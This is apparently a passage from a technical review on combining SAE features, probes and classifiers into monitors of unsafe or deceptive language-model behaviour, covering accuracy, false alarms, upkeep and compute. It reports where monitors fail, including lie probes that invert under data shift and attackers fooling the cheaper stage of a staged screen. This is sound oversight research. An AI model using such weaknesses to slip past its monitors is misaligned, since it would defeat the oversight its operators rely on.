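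Ghahramani and Kim tried two ways of modelling dependence between classifiers. One adds a hidden label for whether a record is easy or hard, much like the easy and hard positives in the earlier examples. It was never worse than a majority vote. The other estimates how strongly each pair of classifiers tends to agree. It reduced errors on handwritten digits but raised the error rate from 7.6% to 9.0% in one test on DNA sequences, perhaps because the dataset was small. Its exact calculation also grows exponentially with the number of classifiers.

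Later work extends these models. *Bayesian Classifier Combination* (2012), a conference paper by Kim and Ghahramani, develops the same framework. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2022) combines classifiers that output probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (2025) estimates the dependence between human experts and classifiers as examples arrive, so it would suit a monitor whose reviewers also make mistakes.

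### Choosing a method

The number of labelled positives limits how complicated the combination can be. The cut-offs below are rough guides, based on about ten labelled positives per weight in an ensemble of five to ten detectors.

| Labelled positives | Dependence between detectors | Need for a calibrated probability | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or very few | Little overlap, or unknown | Low, because a reviewer checks every alarm | Flag a record if any detector fires |
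| None or very few | Some overlap, close to conditional independence | Moderate | Bayesian classifier combination with at least three detectors and informative priors |
| 10 to 50 | Any | Moderate | BMA over a short list of rules that includes "either fires" |
| 50 to 500 | Similar among positives and negatives | High | One regularised logistic regression on all detectors |
| Over 500 | Different among positives and negatives | High | Logistic regression with terms for pairs of detectors |
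| Over 500, with many in each group of records | Varies with the kind of record | High | Hierarchical stacking or input-adaptive BMA |
| Any number | Detectors are rival versions of one signal, and only one is right | Any | BMA over single detectors |

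## Measured gains and costs against a single feature

An ensemble is worth building only if it beats its best member on new records by enough to justify the extra resources it needs. Few experiments have tested this with precise, low-recall detectors of unsafe behaviour. The closest experiments combine either precise rules for a task outside AI safety or safety detectors that already have fairly high recall.

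### Precise rules joined by "or"

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that, much like Kumar's feature, rarely fire wrongly but miss many positives. The researchers found the rules by training decision trees to predict, from the activations in a layer of an image classifier, whether an image has some property, such as showing the digit 1. Each path that ends in training images of only one kind becomes a rule, such as "neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94". On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, earlier work had found that such rules averaged 99.6% precision and 60.3% recall, with a minimum recall of 28.7%.

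The ensemble fires if any of its rules fires. For the main comparison, the researchers combined the ten rules with the highest recall on the training images. Compared with the earlier method, which leaves the rules separate, recall on test images rose by 25.8% on MNIST and 30.8% on lymphoma images, while precision fell by only 0.9% and 0.7%, respectively.

Each image follows a single path through a tree, so rules from the same tree never overlap and their recalls add up. In an example from the paper, one rule catches 2,900 of 4,000 positives with 31 false alarms, and another catches the remaining 1,100 with 221 false alarms. Together they catch all 4,000 with 94.1% precision, compared with 98.9% for the first rule alone.

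These results show how well an ensemble can do under ideal conditions. The tree had split one property among several rules, much as an SAE can split a concept among features, and combining the rules recovered the property. Combining all of a tree's rules for a property gives the tree's own classification, so the whole tree would be a tougher baseline than a single rule. The lymphoma test was also easier than a real diagnosis because it used only image patches that an existing classifier had labelled with a score above 95%.

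### One hundred features against one

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared different numbers of SAE features directly. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the kind Munigety used, where the model has to name the person who receives an object. The model was wrong on 61, and these failures are the positives.

The researchers ranked the 24,576 features of an SAE by how much their average activation differed between failures and successes. They then trained a logistic regression on the top features. They did this five times, each time training on four fifths of the sentences and testing on the rest.

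| Input to the regression | Mean AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.839 | 0.035 |
| 5 features | 0.838 | 0.034 |
| 10 features | 0.837 | 0.036 |
| 20 features | 0.872 | 0.032 |
| 50 features | 0.920 | 0.017 |
| 100 features | 0.927 | 0.011 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 | 0.017 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 | 0.023 |

The top feature fired on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, so its precision was 93.3% and its recall 68.9%. All 45 of these sentences had "the keys" as the object, so the feature was effectively a detector of the word "keys". For some reason GPT-2 small almost always failed on these sentences, while it failed on only 7.5% of the others.

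This explains why five or ten features did no better than one. The AUC of a detector that only fires or stays silent is

(1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.689 − 0.013) / 2 = 0.838

which is almost exactly what the regressions on one, five and ten features scored. The other nine features probably responded to the same sentences. Their differences between failures and successes were nearly as large as the top feature's, and when the researchers removed the "keys" sentences, the number of statistically significant features fell from 146 to 5. The flat start is therefore a result of ranking features one by one, which ignores overlap. Greedy selection would have looked for features that fire on the other 19 failures.

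The later rise to 0.927 is less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends mostly on those 19 failures. The ranking also used all 300 sentences, including those held out for testing. However, the last two rows involve no selection and reach about the same AUC, so the information seems to be present. A hundred features did much better than one, but no better than the activations the SAE computed them from.

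### SAE features against dense activations

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) make the same comparison for lie detection on a larger model, Gemma 2 27B. They trained separate probes on the raw (or dense) activations of layer 31 and on the 131,072 features of an SAE for that layer, using 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then evaluated the probes on tests from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of several kinds of lies told by language models.

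The table gives AUROCs for two probes. The transferred probe is a logistic regression trained on the 1,000 examples. The matched probe is trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Lie in the test set | Transferred: dense | Transferred: SAE | Matched: dense | Matched: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
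| False claims about being human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Most of the transferred probes did no better than chance, so they provide little evidence about which input is better. The matched probes, which are more informative, averaged 0.773 on dense activations and 0.768 on SAE features. Moustafa and colleagues did not run significance tests, but a difference this small gives no reason to prefer either input. Turning activations into features neither added useful information nor lost much. However, these probes could use every feature in the SAE, while an ensemble of ten would have far less information.

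### Combining safety classifiers

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a detector of harmful prompts and responses. SIREN trains a probe on every layer of a language model, keeps the activation entries that the probes rely on most, and feeds them into a small neural network. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes had an average F1 of about 79% over seven datasets, and SIREN reached 86.7%. Layers therefore seem to complement one another, although some of the gain may come from the neural network, which can learn patterns that a linear probe can't.

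The researchers then stacked SIREN detectors from four different base models, training a second small network on their outputs. The best stack combined three models and scored 87.7%, one point above the best single detector. This stack had the highest test score of the 11 combinations, so part of the gain may be luck. Only four of the 11 beat the best single detector.

Llama 3.1 8B accounts for most of the failures. All four combinations without it beat their best member, while six of the seven that included it did worse than theirs. Yet it had the second-best detector when used alone, so an operator could not have known from individual scores to leave it out. Jiao and colleagues' results for pairs don't support their suggestion that mixing model families tends to help, since the four mixed pairs averaged 86.1% and the two same-family pairs 86.4%.

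McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues combined two detectors only on cases where the first gave an uncertain result. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes interactions (those where a wrong answer could do real harm, such as some medical conversations). The training used about 8,000 synthetic examples, and the testing used six other datasets. The probe scored every interaction. A language-model classifier also scored a chosen share of them, those with probe scores closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores.

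Combining the probe with the language model beat using either alone across a range of computing budgets. Adding a second classifier improved results even when it was Gemma 3 1B, a small model that did worse than the probe. A weaker detector can therefore help if it makes different mistakes and is used only where the stronger one is inconclusive.

Centring the range of uncertain scores on the median suits a balanced dataset, where the median lies roughly between the two classes. If only 1% of records were positive, the median would be the score of a typical negative, and the second classifier would run on records that are not in doubt. For rare behaviour, an operator would need to centre the range on the alarm threshold instead.

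### Where the gains shrink

Averaging two detectors' scores often works no better than using the better detector alone. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, had small vision-language models judge whether the scene in a photograph made a request dangerous, such as asking for camera settings while standing on a railway track. They averaged the scores of ten pairs of models, and only two of the averages beat the better model in the pair.

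They then related each pair's gain in AUROC to the properties of its members, over five benchmarks. Using two different base models added 0.011 to the gain if the members were equally good. Each 0.1 difference in the members' AUROC reduced the gain by about 0.044, so a difference of only 0.025 was enough to cancel the benefit of a different base model. Lower correlation between the members' errors also helped, but much less than similar quality. On one benchmark, the average error correlation was 0.39 in pairs with the same base model and 0.27 in the other pairs, a difference that would add about 0.009 to the gain.

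The two members of the best pair had AUROCs of 0.860 and 0.859 on one benchmark, and averaging their scores raised the AUROC to 0.898. On two other benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.005. When Barrios and Barrios repeated the whole procedure on resampled data, including the choice of pair, the average gain was 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.030 to 0.041.

These findings apply to averages with roughly equal weights, where a weak member dilutes a strong member's score. A union of precise detectors is less vulnerable because a member with low recall can't cancel another member's alarm and can do harm only by adding false alarms.

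*Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) estimated the most that combining two models could improve detection of encrypted connections through which attackers control hacked computers. Some of the models used packet sizes and timing, and others used the unencrypted messages that set up each connection. The study compared each pair with an ideal combiner that is right whenever at least one of the two models is right. The ideal combiner beat the better model by 0.112 for the two weakest models, but by only 0.011 for the strongest timing model paired with a model of the set-up messages.

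The margin shrank because the models failed on the same connections. The two models in a pair were both wrong on 14% to 17% of all connections, and the errors of the two strongest models had a Yule's Q of 0.983.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.878 |
| One model trained on all the features | 0.859 |
| Best model on one kind of feature | 0.856 |
| Stacking | 0.781 |
| Labelling every connection as an attack | 0.711 |

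The average led the next-best method by 0.019, but scores varied by about 0.13 between parts of the data, so the ranking is uncertain. The ranking also reversed at a strict false-positive rate of 1%, where the single model trained on all the features caught 13.2% of the attack connections and the average caught none. An ensemble chosen for its F1 can therefore miss every attack at the threshold a monitor needs.

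None of these safety and security experiments measured how much recall an ensemble of precise features adds at a very low false-positive rate, which its operator would want to know.

### False alarms and labels

A union's false alarms add up unless its detectors raise them on the same records, and this matters more as positives become rarer. At a base rate of 0.01%, 10,000 records contain one positive, and detector A raises about four false alarms for each positive it catches. Adding three independent detectors with the same error rates catches 0.43 more positives per 10,000 records and raises three more false alarms, or about seven for each additional positive. The ratio is higher because the earlier detectors have already caught some of the positives that the later ones detect.

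An ensemble also needs more labelled positives than a single feature does. Choosing one feature and estimating its two error rates requires labels, but using ten also requires labels to measure how much each one adds to the others and, for a calibrated probability, to weight them. Searching among more candidates also finds more features that look precise by chance.

Those labels might be more useful for training a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labelled examples from the data a probe would run on raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. That is a larger gain than any of the combinations of full detectors above achieved on average. Synthetic labels can reduce the need for real ones. For example, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000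 prompts written by Claude models.

### Upkeep after retraining

All of these experiments used a fixed model, so the work of upkeep has to be estimated by reasoning. Retraining changes a model's activations, so the SAE may reconstruct them less accurately, and a feature may fire more often, less often or on different texts. The operator then has to run the labelled records again and check every threshold. A single feature has one threshold, and an ensemble of ten has ten, plus any weights. Most of this work is automatic if the operator has kept the labelled records.

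Upkeep becomes much harder if the SAE needs retraining. The new SAE has a new dictionary, with no fixed counterpart to feature 17,491 in the old one. The operator would have to select all the members again and work out what each one responds to. A probe avoids this step because retraining it on the stored records produces new weights directly.

The feature selected can change with the sample of sentences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated their analysis on five random samples, using the same model and SAE. GPT-2 small failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" sentences in every sample, but the "keys" feature above ranked first in only one. Three other features ranked first in the remaining four.

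Detectors that read only text, such as keyword rules or separate classifiers, don't depend on the model's activations. After the model is retrained, a text detector in the ensemble keeps working while the operator updates the activation-based ones, although the retrained model may also write differently.

### Explaining an alarm

When a union raises an alarm, the operator can see which feature fired and on which words. This helps a reviewer who has to decide quickly whether the alarm is right. A weighted sum of 100 features is harder to explain, and a dense probe gives only a score.

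However, a feature's label can mislead a reviewer. An automatic labelling system described the "keys" feature in GPT-2 small as "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts" and scored that description 96 out of 100, but the sentences being examined were about one person handing another a set of keys.

An accurate label also doesn't explain why the model failed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature's contribution from the activations and reran the 45 sentences. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature might be a by-product of the real cause, or one of several causes. An ensemble doesn't solve this problem, and it gives the operator more labels to check.

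### Errors shared under a change of data

Detectors that complement each other on the test set may still fail together when the data change. In another part of their study, Moustafa and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on Mistral Small 3.1's activations for the same examples, then tested them on cases where the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. At both layers tested, all five had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than lies. An average of the five would almost certainly have done the same. The activations contained the necessary information, since the matched probes reached 0.94 and 0.95. Using different kinds of probe did not help because all five were trained on the same kinds of lies.

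Using different inputs gives some protection, but only as long as one input stays reliable. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues simulated attackers who make their connections look harmless. When the attackers disguised packet sizes and timing, the F1 of the model that relied on those features fell from 0.856 to 0.077. The model that used set-up messages was unaffected, and combining the two kinds of feature could still detect some of these attacks. When the attackers disguised both kinds, every model's F1 fell to about 0.07, though this took more work because they had to fake 54 features instead of 15.

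Features from one SAE share both the model and the SAE's training data, so they resemble the five probes more than the two kinds of traffic data. If an SAE never learned to represent a new kind of unsafe behaviour, all of its features may miss it.

### Computation

The number of features hardly affects the amount of computation if they all come from one SAE. An SAE with 960 inputs and 30,720 features, the largest size in Kumar's experiments, needs about 29 million multiplications per token to compute all its features. SmolLM2-360M needs roughly 360 million, so the SAE adds about 8%. If each feature has its own fixed threshold, the operator can compute only the features in the ensemble. Ten features then take 9,600 multiplications per token, compared with 960 for one, and both are negligible.

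Kumar's feature is an exception because it uses the difference between the backdoored model's activations and the original model's. The operator would also have to run the original model on the same text, at least up to the relevant layer. This would take far more compute than running the SAE, whether the ensemble had one feature or ten.

Separate models take a lot of computation to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several monitors for detecting requests for help with biological weapons, and gave the approximate computation each uses as a share of that used by the model it guards. The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the true ones would reveal confidential details of the guarded model.

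| Monitor | Added computation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own activations | 0.1% |
| Model's last layer, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% |
| Separate classifiers, smallest to largest | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 25% |

Four separate classifiers that each add 9% would add 36% in total. Stacking SIREN detectors also requires running several base models, which Jiao and colleagues estimate takes twice the compute of a single detector.

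### The case for one dense probe

A dense probe is the strongest alternative to an ensemble of features. It takes about as much computation to run as a single feature, has one threshold and one set of error rates, and learns all its weights together, so it doesn't count overlapping signals twice. In the comparison by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe that took the highest value of a running average over the tokens outperformed a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the guarded model, but did worse than one that used 9%.

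Features also did no better than the probe in direct comparisons. Raw activations did as well as 100 features in GPT-2 small and as well as an entire SAE in Gemma 2 27B. An operator with enough labelled positives to choose and weight an ensemble usually has enough to train a probe on the same activations, and should at least test one as a baseline.

There are three arguments for an ensemble. First, an operator can find candidate features without labels by reading the texts that activate them, which helps when there are too few known cases to train a probe. Second, reviewers can understand a feature's alarms more easily than a probe's. Third, a probe that does well on average may do poorly at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the high-stakes probes caught only about 43% of cases, while a 70-billion-parameter language model caught about 55%. A set of very precise features might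 do better at that rate, but none of these experiments compared features with a probe at a fixed low false-positive rate.

A single probe can also be too general for a target made up of several behaviours, as Natarajan and colleagues found with deception. Moustafa and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. A probe trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best on any of their four tests. They suggest training specialised probes and routing each case to the right one, but did not test this. Such a system would still be an ensemble, but of dense probes instead of SAE features.

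### Precise ensembles and staged screening

Unlike a union of precise detectors, many monitoring systems start with a high-recall stage that uses few resources per record. It passes suspicious records to a second stage, which uses more resources and removes most of the false alarms. Even a union of four independent detectors like A would be a poor first stage, because 32 of 100 positives would never reach the second.

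When nearly all traffic is harmless, the cost of a staged system is

total cost = cost of first stage + share of harmless records passed on × cost of second stage

If a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the guarded model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier that uses as much as the model, the two together use 5.1% of the model's computation on harmless prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a good first stage cut the computation used by their most compute-intensive classifier more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

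In some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the compute-intensive classifier alone. The researchers think this was because the probe and the classifier made different errors, so the probe removed many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. A staged system flags a record only if both stages do, so it raises fewer false alarms when the stages' false alarms fall on different records.

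An attacker can get past a staged system by fooling either stage, and the first stage, which uses less compute, may be the easier target. To get past a union, an attacker must evade every detector in it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that they did not test their systems against attackers who knew about the systems, so performance under a direct attack could be considerably worse.

An operator can also run a two-stage system alongside the union of four precise detectors. Suppose the first stage catches 95 of 100 positives and passes on 990 of 9,900 negatives, and the second stage flags 90% of those positives and 1% of those negatives. The staged system catches about 86 positives and raises 10 false alarms, and its expensive second-stage classifier runs on 1,085 records. If the union sends its alarms straight to a reviewer, it would catch about 10 of the 14 or 15 positives that the staged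 system misses and add four false alarms. This assumes that the union does as well on those positives as on others. If they are harder to detect, it would catch fewer.
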